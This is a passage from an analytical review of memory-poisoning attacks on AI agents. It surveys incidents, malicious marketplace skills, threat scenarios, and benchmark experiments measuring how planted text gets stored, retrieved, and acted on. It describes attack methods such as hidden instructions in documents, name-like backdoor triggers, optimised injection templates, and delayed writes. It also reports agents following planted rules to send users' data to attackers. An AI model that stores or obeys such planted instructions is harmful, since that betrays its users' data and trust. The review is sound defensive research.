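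Microsoft suggests that the technique is "already widespread". Its evidence, 31 companies in two months of email, is thin, but the availability of free tools makes the claim plausible. A stored recommendation plausibly has some effect too, since *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audited six models and found that stored preferences for news outlets changed which outlets the models cited.

Companies that use Microsoft's security products can learn a little more than the published figures show. One of the searches lists employees who clicked such a link. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator could then look through the memories saved for those employees. Without a log of memory actions, though, the administrator couldn't tell whether Copilot had saved an entry that is now gone.

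### Files that agents load in every session

Other attempts target the text files that agents load when they start. OpenClaw users can install "skills", packages of third-party instructions published on the ClawHub marketplace. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026), from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a public skill called devinism. The skill is presented as the first AI religion and as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Its instructions tell the user to run an installer, which adds text to AGENTS.md and to SOUL.md, the file that Zenity's attack also changed. Agents load both files at every run, and deleting the skill may leave the added text in place.

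Such files count as long-term memory here because their text survives the session and enters the context of later ones. However, an installer edited the files rather than the agent deciding to save anything, so devinism is limited as evidence in the same way as Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code. It does show that someone has publicly distributed a tool that plants lasting text in an agent's memory. VirusTotal doesn't report how many users were affected, and the skill's stated purpose is plainly odd.

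Malicious software packages could plant text in the same way. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported on TrapDoor, an attack that used packages on npm and Crates.io, which distribute JavaScript and Rust code. Several package names, such as "llm-context-compressor" and "crypto-credential-scanner", were likely to appeal to people building with language models or cryptocurrency. A list of packages can't show how many agents later loaded altered text.

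Coding agents also read instruction files stored in a project. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) points out that these files can influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts, and that developers copy them from one project to another. An agent may follow an instruction file that the developer has never read. These files fit the definition of memory even if a stranger wrote them before the agent's first session.

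### Forcepoint's travel assistant

In August 2026, several news outlets covered a warning about a travel assistant that remembers a fake booking service. The scenario is hypothetical and comes from Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the security company Forcepoint. In it, a company's assistant can browse the web and has long-term memory. The assistant reads a travel advisory with hidden text that names a false emergency booking provider, and stores the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the false provider.

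Nobody observed this happening. The article includes a short program that simulates the scenario, but the program contains no language model. It searches the page for phrases that Faizan put there, saves the text around them, and later inserts that text into a fixed answer. A real model might ignore the hidden sentence, or store it and then check with the user before relying on it. The program can't test either possibility because its outcome is fixed in the code.

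In a note, Faizan calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". This is hard to reconcile with how Forcepoint advertises its wider report on AI agents, which also covers memory poisoning. On the report's advertising page, Forcepoint promises that every finding comes from "a working proof of concept, not a hypothetical".

Some press coverage made Forcepoint's scenario sound like a discovery. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* said the company's analysis "found" that a web page can plant a fake vendor or security rule, which an agent then recalls as fact months later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* more carefully called the work a threat model, a description of how an attack could proceed. It added that memory poisoning had already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Those attacks were researchers' demonstrations,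 so they make Forcepoint's scenario believable but don't show that it has happened.

### The autumn of 2026

In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quoted David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, as warning that a false fact planted once "may be recalled and acted on weeks later". Like Forcepoint's article, this describes a possibility.

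One of the season's largest thefts involved an AI tool, but it shouldn't count as a case of memory poisoning because the reported account includes no planted memory. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to gain control of two developers' systems.

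The investigation is still a useful comparison. Binance had a strong reason to investigate after losing $6.3 billion, and the loss was traced to a compromised developer tool that an engineer had downloaded in June. A user whose assistant recommends a slightly worse invoicing service has no reason to investigate.

### Why the evidence is thin

The delay between exposure and effect makes memory poisoning hard to recognize. In Microsoft's invented story, the finance chief doesn't remember clicking the button, which is realistic. By the time a planted entry affects the agent's behavior, the user may have deleted the email or closed the page weeks earlier. Even someone who finds the entry may not know where it came from unless the product records its source.

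A biased recommendation also looks like any other. A skill called money-radar, which Unit 42 found on ClawHub between February and May 2026, offered comparisons of banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, with links that identified the publisher as the referrer. Its instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the user would see only what appeared to be expert advice.

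I would not call money-radar memory poisoning, since its instructions stayed in a skill that the user had chosen to install.

The scheme that Unit 42 exposed shows how little a user might notice. Unit 42 was able to expose it because anyone can download and read skills from ClawHub. A memory store is private to its user, so outside researchers can't search a million accounts for the same suspicious sentence. The companies that run the assistants could, within the limits of their privacy rules, but none appears to have published a count of affected accounts.

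For these reasons, the lack of confirmed incidents is only weak evidence that incidents are rare. The evidence is probably stronger for some attacks than for others. A planted entry that makes an agent send private data to an outside server creates network traffic that a company might detect, while one that makes the agent favor a certain brand leaves almost no trace.

### Why counting attempts doesn't measure harm

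Suppose one of Microsoft's 50 prompts went out in a newsletter, 1,000 readers clicked the link, and the assistant saved the entry for 300 of them. The write rate would be 30 percent, or zero if the assistant's protections had blocked every write. Microsoft's count would include the prompt once in either case.

For any of those 300 people to be harmed, they would still have to ask a relevant question later, get a different answer because of the entry, act on it, and end up worse off as a result. Many might never ask. The company might also be a good choice, in which case the user has lost an impartial answer but perhaps no money.

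Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious depend on who does the counting. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, or about 2 percent. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender had found about 17 percent of the skills it analyzed in the marketplace's first weeks to be malicious. Both figures are shares of the skills examined, so they don't measure how often malicious skills were installed or how much harm they caused.

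Even a single skill can be hard to classify. According to *ClawdPwned*, one of the 49, a skill by the publisher cgallic, poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal examined what seems to be the same skill, which has the agent check a file every four hours and contact a server for new instructions. VirusTotal considered the mechanism dangerous but thought the current content looked like an art project or a social experiment.

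Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that VirusTotal received a steadily rising number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions during 2026, and caution that not all of the files were necessarily harmful. The rise could be due to more attacks, more skills, or more people checking them.

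## Experiments on writing, retrieval and use

Unlike demonstrations and field reports, controlled experiments can measure how often attacks succeed, because researchers decide how many hostile texts the agent reads and can check its memory after each one. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026 on open-source agents and reconstructions of commercial assistants.

### From database access to a single document

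Early experiments gave the attacker more access than a stranger normally has. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. In MINJA (2025), the attacker could only send the agent queries, as any user can. But Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *MemPoison* (2026) that MINJA needs a separate hostile text for each question it targets.

They also object that both attacks assume the system stores text exactly as it arrives. Many memory systems instead select what seems worth keeping and reword it. That can break a backdoor, an entry designed to stay inactive until a later request contains a certain phrase, because nothing will activate the entry if the system drops or rewords the phrase. Wang and colleagues make the phrase look like a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarize. They also link it to the false content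 in a single statement, so that the system is more likely to store both together. Their attack reached success rates of up to 95 percent. However, the phrase has to appear again later, in a document or in the user's own words, so a single exposure is not always enough.

The other 2026 experiments don't require such a phrase, because the false statement works as long as its meaning survives. In most of them, the hostile text is in a document that the agent reads while doing something else, as with the invoice email.

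### Different names for the same measurements

The write rate measures how often a planted entry is stored, the retrieval rate measures how often it is loaded into a later context, and the use rate measures how often it affects behavior.

The papers use other names, and the same abbreviation can mean different things in different papers. Pulipaka and colleagues use "IR" for injection rate, a write rate. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for incorporation rate, a retrieval rate. "ASR" normally stands for attack success rate, but Dash and colleagues apply it to writing alone. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) uses it for the share of four-session runs in which the agent sent data to the attacker at least once. An "ASR" of 67 percent from one paper and one of 42 percent from another may therefore not be comparable, because the first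 may count stored notes and the second completed thefts.

### Seven hundred documents

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published a test in which they paired 700 documents with things an attacker might want an assistant to remember. The documents included news articles, court decisions, patents, emails and source code. Of the attacker's goals, 500 concerned behavior, such as a false brand preference, a political opinion or an invented illness, and 200 concerned actions, such as copying every backup to an outside server or leaving a clause out of offer letters. In each case, the user asked an ordinary question about a document that ended with the hostile text.

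The attack used the same template for every document and goal. A language model proposed versions of the template and criticized the ones that failed, and the team kept the version that worked best on models outside the final test. The results therefore apply to a carefully developed attack. An older attack, which hid the goal in a fake user review, did much worse on some models. It planted fewer than 5 percent of the behavior goals on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 62 to 79 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

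The team tested two ways of managing memory, one of which gave the model a tool for saving memories itself. GPT-5.5 saved the planted statement in 99.8 percent of the behavior cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 percent. Every model saved a smaller share of the action goals, ranging from 97.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 6.5 percent for Sonnet.

In the other arrangement, a separate, cheaper model read the user's question and the assistant's answer afterwards and decided what to store. It never saw the document, so it could store the false statement only if the assistant's answer included it. Write rates fell on all six models, and for behavior goals GPT-5.5 dropped to 75.0 percent and Sonnet to 13.6 percent. Write rates also depended heavily on which model decided what to store. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted statement in 24 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite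 in 64 percent. The main experiment used Flash-Lite, so its write rates would have been lower with a more selective model.

### What a write rate depends on

Whether a model saved a statement from the hostile text depended heavily on the wording. In a smaller test, Pulipaka and colleagues tried twenty versions of the text on three models. When the text explicitly asked the model to save the statement, Kimi K2.6 did so in about 96 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 98 percent. When the text mentioned the statement only in passing, the rates were 3 and 8 percent. Most of the writes in the main experiment thus came from a model obeying a command in a document, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would save a plausible falsehood without being told to.

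The software around the model mattered about as much. The team rebuilt each company's setup, including the system prompt, the memory tool and the way documents appear in the context, partly from leaked prompts. They then swapped the setups on 100 cases. GPT-5.5 saved the planted statement in 97 percent of cases in the OpenAI-style setup, but in only 3 percent in the Anthropic-style one and 1 percent in the Google-style one. Sonnet saved it in 36 percent of cases in the Anthropic-style setup and 77 percent in the OpenAI-style one. So the near-perfect figure for GPT-5.5 applies to one model in one reconstructed product, and changing the product might remove most of the problem without changing the model. Some of Sonnet's resistance does seem to come from the model itself, since even in the OpenAI-style setup it saved 56 percent of the action goals, against 94 percent for GPT-5.5.

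The language of the document and the existing contents of the store had less effect on write rates. When the documents were in twenty other languages and the attack was still in English, the rates were close to those for English documents. Harmless memories already in the store changed the rates only slightly for most models.

The models also differed in what they told the user when they saved nothing. In these cases, Sonnet warned the user about the document's suspicious instruction in 42 percent of behavior cases and 61 percent of action cases. The other models usually answered the question without mentioning the instruction. This protects the memory just as well, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may give it to another assistant.

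Because the laboratory arrangements were reconstructions, Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attacks by hand on the real websites. For each product, they used 25 attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of the 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory when none appeared. These results are good evidence that the reconstructions resemble the products, but they don't measure how often attacks in general succeed, because the team had already discarded those that failed. Claude, for example, saved 24 of these preselected attacks although it had earlier rejected most of the action goals. The team also stopped once a memory was saved, so the test doesn't show whether saved memories changed later conversations on those sites.

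### Related and unrelated requests

To study retrieval and use, Pulipaka and colleagues themselves put planted entries into memory stores, alongside harmless memories. Relying on successful attacks would have given them only about 15 action entries from Sonnet, too few to learn much from. To get realistic wording, they asked each model directly to save the attacker's statement, and if a model refused, they used another model's version. They then tested each entry in one new session without the original document. Half of the sessions concerned a related topic, and half concerned something else.

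In most of these tests, a language model chose which memories to load. It loaded the planted entry for 90 to 98 percent of related requests and 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Once an entry was in the context, the models also used it more often on related topics. On those topics, behavior entries influenced 42 percent (GPT-5.4) to 85 percent (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of conversations, and agents followed 60 to 89 percent of action entries. On unrelated topics, the rates were 0 to 6 percent for behavior entries and 6 to 17 percent for action entries.

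Pulipaka and colleagues think the attack works mainly because an entry on the same topic as the request looks like background the assistant should take into account. The agent completes the user's task and treats the attacker's addition as one of the user's requirements.

Similarity search protected much less against planted action entries than against planted behavior entries. The team tested a search that always returns the closest entries, however poor the match. Even when it returned only five of 40 to 60 memories, it loaded planted action entries for 98 to 99 percent of unrelated requests. The team's explanation is that an instruction about how to carry out work resembles almost any request to carry out work. Behavior entries, such as a false brand preference, appeared for only 3 to 6 percent of unrelated requests when the search returned five memories, and for 34 to 44 percent when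 it returned fifteen.

A low write rate is not enough to protect an agent. Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 percent of the action goals it read in documents, yet it followed 60 percent of the action entries that the researchers placed in its context as memories for related tasks. Such entries can get into memory without the model saving them, as in Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code, or a more permissive model could have saved them.

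Instructions to send private data out were among the hardest to plant, but once they were loaded, every model followed them more often than any other kind. Across related and unrelated tasks combined, Sonnet followed 44 percent of these entries, compared with 33 percent of all action entries. A model seems to recognize the danger more easily when the request is in a stranger's document than when its own notes describe the transfer as routine.

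### When the rates can be multiplied

Multiplying the three rates gives the success rate of the whole attack only if researchers measure each rate on the cases that got through the previous stage. The separate tests instead used different samples and included entries that the model under test might never have written. For GPT-5.4 and related action goals, the product of the separate rates (97.0, 98 and 83 percent) is about 79 percent, but when Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same cases from document to final action, the attack succeeded in 63.0 percent. For Sonnet and behavior goals, the product is about 40 percent, but the measured rate was 52.0 percent.

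An appendix to the study gives these coupled results for five of the six models. The table lists them next to the separate write and use rates. The write rates are for models with their own memory tool, and the last four columns cover only related requests.

| Model | Behavior goals written | Action goals written | Behavior entries used | Action entries used | Whole attack, behavior | Whole attack, action |
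|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | not given | not given |

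Sonnet's 3.0 percent rate for actions comes from 100 attempts, in which it wrote three entries to memory. The software later loaded all three, and the agent followed them. Three cases are too few to establish a use rate of 100 percent, but they are consistent with Sonnet's main protection being that it rarely writes such entries.

For unrelated requests, the whole attack succeeded in at most 1 percent of behavior cases and 5 percent of action cases. With similarity search, the highest estimate for unrelated actions is 27.5 percent, on Gemini. That estimate could easily be far off because its use rate comes from a dozen cases with the other retrieval method.

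The coupled results come close to measuring an attack's per-session reach, the share of all later sessions in which the attacker gets what they want, but they cover only sessions chosen for their topic. If one in ten of a user's sessions concerned the topic of the planted entry, the 58.0 percent for GPT-5.5 would fall to about 6 percent of all sessions. The chance of at least one success over many sessions would be higher, and experiments on long runs measure that chance directly.

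### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences come from the software around the model. On OpenClaw, 34.25 percent of attacks left a planted entry in memory, and 17.40 percent of those entries changed what the agent did in a follow-up session on a related subject. On Hermes the figures were 66.67 and 64.70 percent.

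Both stages used the same cases, so here the figures can be multiplied for each type of attack. Averaged over the types, the full attack succeeded about 5 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and its small memory fills up and needs condensing sooner, which gives hostile text another chance to enter memory. The version of Hermes tested also loaded its notes automatically, while OpenClaw had to search for them.

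OpenClaw and Hermes differed most on false facts that contained no command. OpenClaw stored 8.33 percent of them, and Hermes stored 64.50 percent. In the wording test by Pulipaka and colleagues, statements without a clear request were almost never stored. Together, these results suggest that plausible falsehoods are a serious problem mainly for agents instructed to save things on their own initiative.

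The most successful method on OpenClaw was delaying the write until the user says something like "yes", as Johann Rehberger had done with Gemini. It planted an entry in 67.89 percent of cases, but only 14 percent of those entries had any effect on the follow-up session. On Hermes, repeating a claim across several texts worked best. It planted an entry in 85.17 percent of cases, and 70 percent of those entries affected the follow-up session.

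The comparison has some weaknesses. Other models might behave differently in the same two agents. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text in a block marked as outside data, a mark that real emails don't carry, instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. The OpenClaw figures also predate OpenClaw's switch to loading some notes automatically.

### Facts, actions and preferences

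Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench, a benchmark with 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. They tested an agent modeled on OpenClaw with five different language models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In each case the agent received a hostile request, which it could act on by changing its memory or another lasting store. The team then ended the session, deleted the conversation and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session. They followed each case through every stage and ran the whole test three times.

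On average, the agents wrote the planted content to memory in 77.4 percent of cases. The software loaded 86.3 percent of what they had written, and the agents acted on 64.6 percent of what it loaded. Overall, 41.9 percent of the attacks succeeded from start to finish.

That average covers models that fail at very different points. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 wrote only 37.0 percent of the planted content to memory but acted on everything that was later loaded, and the attack succeeded 34.6 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 96.3 percent but acted on only 39.6 percent of what was loaded, and the attack succeeded 28.4 percent of the time. A better filter on writing would help Llama a great deal, and more than it would help GLM.

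The reasons for failure also varied by stage. Most failed writes were open refusals (71.3 percent). When planted content didn't reach the context, it was usually because the agent never searched its memory (79.4 percent). Stores that are always loaded put the planted content into every later context, while stores that the agent has to search did so only about half the time. When the content was in the context but the agent didn't follow it, the most common reason was that the agent kept to its existing criteria for the decision (52.7 percent).

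The attacker's goal made the biggest difference. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6 percent of cases, compared with 35.5 percent for attacks that changed an action and 6.8 percent for attacks on preferences.

### Do planted preferences work?

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, who found false preferences easy to plant and often effective. Brand promotion influenced 41.5 percent of conversations on average across related and unrelated topics, more than any other kind of behavior entry. Different models can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both studies tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, it used 85 percent of behavior entries on related topics. In the other study, preference attacks on it succeeded in 7.4 percent of the shopping cases, 14.8 percent of the travel cases and 41.2 percent of the finance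 cases, though the finance figure varied widely between repetitions.

The gap is partly due to the 6.8 percent covering the whole attack, while the 85 percent is a use rate for entries already in the context. But in XSPI-Bench, DeepSeek wrote at least 97 percent of all planted content to memory, and the software loaded at least 97 percent of that into the context. Most of the failed preference attacks on DeepSeek must therefore have failed at the last stage, when the false preference was already in the context.

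The scoring accounts for some of the rest. Pulipaka and colleagues used a language model as judge and counted any detectable influence on the conversation. If only strong influence counts, DeepSeek's overall rate drops from 45.5 to 38.0 percent. But at least 70 of the 100 related conversations must still have been strongly affected, because only six unrelated ones showed any influence. A stricter judge would not bring the rate for related conversations anywhere near 7 percent.

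How the entries got into memory doesn't explain much either. In one set of tests the researchers inserted them by hand, and in Xie and colleagues' study the agent wrote them after a hostile request. But in the table's coupled results, where the models had written the entries themselves, the behavior figures still range from 41.0 to 73.9 percent.

More likely, the two teams mean different things by "preference." In the conversations of Pulipaka and colleagues, a planted entry usually states something about the user, such as a favorite brand, and the user then asks open questions. An assistant that mentions the brand has already been influenced, and it has no particular reason to doubt the entry. Xie and colleagues tried to sway a choice between limited options for which the agent had its own criteria, so a planted preference succeeded only if it changed the choice. An entry saying that the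 user likes a brand may work more like a false fact than like a preference in Xie and colleagues' sense.

If that is right, the business that wants Copilot to remember it as a trusted source has a good chance when a user asks broadly for a recommendation, but a much worse one when the user asks for the cheapest option that meets five requirements. Neither team tested this directly. The obvious experiment would keep the planted entry and the model the same and vary only how precisely the user states the request.

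### Storing an instruction without acting on it

Sonnet 4.6 often refused to store hostile instructions but followed many that were already in its memory. Leong looked for the opposite case, a model that stores an instruction and then doesn't act on it. In October 2026, Leong tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in runs of four sessions. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a small document collection and save them. The collection contained a false rule to forward outgoing email to an outside address. Two harmless sessions followed. In the last, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update, and Leong recorded whether the agent sent a copy to the attacker.

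The false rule was easier to write to memory here than in the invoice case, because the user had asked for rules to be saved and the search almost always returned the false one. Even so, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store it. Most of the Google and OpenAI models that stored it also acted on it at least sometimes. Seven of the 29 versions sent data to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others did so less often.

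With the planted rule in memory, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each. This was mostly because the user had asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email at all, rather than because they resisted the rule. In a follow-up by Leong, the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 then included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku in 6 of 20.

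Leong calls the gap between storing and acting the "injection-execution dissociation". The follow-up supports a modest version of the idea, that storing and acting are separate events that researchers need to measure separately. It doesn't identify a kind of model that can safely store hostile instructions. A stored rule that has no effect this week may still take effect later if a suitable request comes.

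The same research also shows that a test can easily give false reassurance. In an earlier test of 21 model versions, the agent had no way to retrieve the malicious document, so the attack failed regardless of the models' judgment. A fault in the memory tool then lowered the results in a previous version of the paper. All of these tests use simulated tools, so Leong makes no claim about how often the attack would work on a real company's agent.

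OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Pulipaka and colleagues ran their experiments, so the rates for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 may not apply to current models. The newer models' rates aren't necessarily lower. In Leong's test, GPT-5 sent data to the attacker in one run out of ten, and its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in all ten.

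## Experiments on how long the influence lasts and how it spreads

Most of the experiments described so far stop after one later session. In real use, the agent keeps writing, loading and rewriting notes over further sessions, so a planted entry might lose its influence, keep it or be copied. *MemoryDojo*, the benchmark that supplied the invoice example, tests this by following agents through as many as 60 sessions.

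### One hostile text, then ordinary work

Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection. The agent works in simulated versions of an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack, and each task is one session. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from the same setting, and most of these sequences have 5 or 10 sessions. Another 31 mix the four settings and have 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but first fill the agent's memory with about 50 harmless conversations.

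The team adds hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and then lets the agent continue with ordinary work. In each setting, the attacker has one specific goal, such as getting the agent to transfer ten dollars to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

The agent uses one of five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps each session as a note and links it to similar notes. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has a small core memory that it loads every time, plus an archive and a conversation history that it searches. Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora also extracts facts, but links them to the sessions they came from. The main tests use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

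The hostile text is either unoptimized or optimized. The unoptimized text is what a competent attacker might write without much testing. For the optimized text, another model proposed versions for each memory system, tried them on practice tasks, and learned whether each failure came from storage, retrieval or use.

### Counting sessions and counting runs

Suppose a run has ten sessions. The agent reads the hostile email in session 1 and does what the attacker wants in sessions 4 and 8. Session 1 doesn't count toward either measure of reach, because memory can't have affected the agent's behavior yet. Sessions 4 and 8 are two of the nine later sessions, so per-session reach is 22 percent. The run also counts toward per-run reach, which requires only one such session.

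If a second run of ten sessions is added in which nothing goes wrong, per-session reach falls to 2 out of 18, or 11 percent, while per-run reach is 1 out of 2, or 50 percent. Per-run reach is more useful when a single bank transfer could ruin the user, while per-session reach is more useful for a slight bias in recommendations, which does its harm through repetition. Per-run reach also tends to rise with the length of the run, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of sessions.

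### Success at exposure and success later

The table gives results for the 93 same-setting runs with GPT-5.6-Luna. "Exposure" is the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in the session where it read the text.

| Memory system | Exposure, unoptimized | Per session, unoptimized | Per run, unoptimized | Exposure, optimized | Per session, optimized | Per run, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
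| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With the optimized text and Graphiti, the attack worked in only 4.3 percent of exposure sessions, but in 30.1 percent of the runs, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once afterwards. For A-MEM, the figures were 19.4 and 71.0 percent. Someone who tested only the exposure sessions would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent with Graphiti almost always resists.

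Part of this gap arises because the attacker has one chance in the exposure session and, on average, seven or eight more in the rest of the run. Comparing single sessions is fairer and shrinks the gap, but a later session was still more than twice as likely to go wrong as the exposure session. The rates were 9.3 against 4.3 percent for Graphiti and 44.0 against 19.4 percent for A-MEM.

With the unoptimized text, by contrast, the attack succeeded more often in the exposure session than in an average later one in all five systems. This difference probably arose from how Yang and colleagues chose the optimized text. Among versions that let the agent complete enough of its ordinary tasks, they kept the one with the highest per-session reach in later practice sessions, without counting immediate success. The results therefore show what an attacker can achieve by aiming at later sessions, but not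 that hostile text generally works better after a delay.

Whether the attack carries over to later sessions also depends on the model. When GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti received the same optimized text, the attack succeeded in 50.5 percent of exposure sessions but only 0.3 percent of later ones. In all five systems, the attack on that model succeeded more often in the exposure session than in later ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded more often in later sessions in three systems, and with GLM-5.3-Flash in two. The search had tuned the text for Luna, which may explain some of the differences between models. Even so, success in the exposure session doesn't reliably predict success in later ones.

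Successes also tended to cluster in certain runs. If Graphiti's 9.3 percent had fallen at random across the later sessions, about 48 percent of runs would have contained at least one success, but only 30.1 percent did. The clustering was stronger for Letta, whose percentages work out to 328 successful sessions in 47 runs, or about seven per affected run.

### Where the five systems differ

Storage rates explain little of the difference between systems. Four stored at least part of the unoptimized text in about 98 percent of runs, and only Mem0, which extracts selected facts, stored it much less often (60.8 percent).

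The systems differed more in retrieval. A-MEM loaded planted content in 89.8 percent of later sessions and Memora in 86.2 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for Graphiti. In one banking run that the team inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word. But its search returns relations between things instead of the original text, and the relations it returned left out the instruction. Memora can load hostile text even when a search finds only a harmless fact, because it follows the link from that fact to the original session and loads the hostile text from there.

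Optimizing the text mainly made the agent more likely to act on an entry once it was loaded. With Letta, the agent acted on the unoptimized text in 23.6 percent of the sessions that loaded it, and on the optimized text in 64.1 percent. The share of the user's tasks that the agent completed also fell from 69.5 percent to 53.7 percent, so the user might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Decay and the part played by always-loaded memory

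In the mixed runs, Yang and colleagues grouped later sessions by how many sessions after the exposure they came. Per-session reach was lower more than thirty sessions after the exposure than in the first ten for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, but stayed near 15 percent for Letta.

Letta's core memory explains this well, since it loads in every session, as Hermes's notes do. In one run the team traced, a core block written in session 1 was still at the top of the loaded memory before session 20. In the other four systems, newer entries gradually push the old entry out of the search results.

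The evidence for the longest distances is weak, however, because only six of the 31 mixed sequences have more than 30 sessions.

Even an entry that is always loaded is more effective in the setting the attacker targeted. Letta's per-session reach was 38.1 percent in tasks from that setting and 6.4 percent in tasks from the other three. Its retrieval rate was almost the same in both cases, so the agent evidently ignored the entry when it was irrelevant to the task. The other systems had a similar gap, and with Graphiti the attack never worked outside its target setting. This fits the single-session experiments, in which agents used planted entries much more often on related topics.

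### Competition from older memories

The runs that began with about 50 harmless conversations resemble an established user's history with an agent. The systems stored the hostile text about as often as before, but per-session reach fell in all five. Memora's was the highest at 5.3 percent, followed by A-MEM's at 4.7 percent. Letta's fell from 14.3 percent to zero.

Letta had the most durable influence on a new user but none on an established one. It still stored the text somewhere in 96.0 percent of these runs, but it loaded planted content in only 7.9 percent of later sessions, down from 55.7 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core and how it summarizes new material. An always-loaded memory may therefore be hard for an attacker to plant content in once it is full of other material, but very useful to an attacker who succeeds.

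The timing of the attack mattered in a similar way. When the team inserted the text halfway through the same-setting runs, Letta's per-session reach dropped from 46.3 to 6.7 percent, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0 to 25.0 percent.

I am wary of treating Letta's zero as evidence of protection, because the search for better hostile text always began with an empty memory. Text designed for a full memory might work better. Many users can also be affected even when the rate per session is low. Memora's rate was 5.3 percent per session but 45.2 percent per run, with an average of about 21 later sessions in each run.

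The main effect of the crowded memory was that A-MEM and Memora retrieved planted content less often. A-MEM loaded it in 38.0 percent of later sessions instead of 70.0 percent, but the agent still acted on loaded content about one time in eight.

A larger store also makes useful memories harder to find. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark happens to share the name *MemPoison* with the attack described earlier, tested Mem0 and another system, MemGPT, with 50, 200 and 500 stored records. As the store grew, corrupted behavior became less common, but accuracy on clean tasks fell too. At 500 records, the corruption rate was still between 39 and 44 percent, so waiting for other records to crowd out a planted entry is an unreliable defense.

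### A hundred sessions without decay

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) found no decay in another experiment. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, an email assistant read one hostile email and then went through up to 100 harmless sessions. In the next session, the user brought up a sensitive subject, such as taxes or health, and the researchers checked whether the assistant emailed the user's private details to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 percent of the time with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory.

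The two results are compatible because the experiments test different situations. In *MemoryDojo*, the later sessions are whatever tasks come next, and many have little to do with the attacker's aim. Das and colleagues always end with the subject that triggers the planted entry. An agent may rarely retrieve an old entry in everyday work but still retrieve it when that subject comes up. The second measurement is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a tax return.

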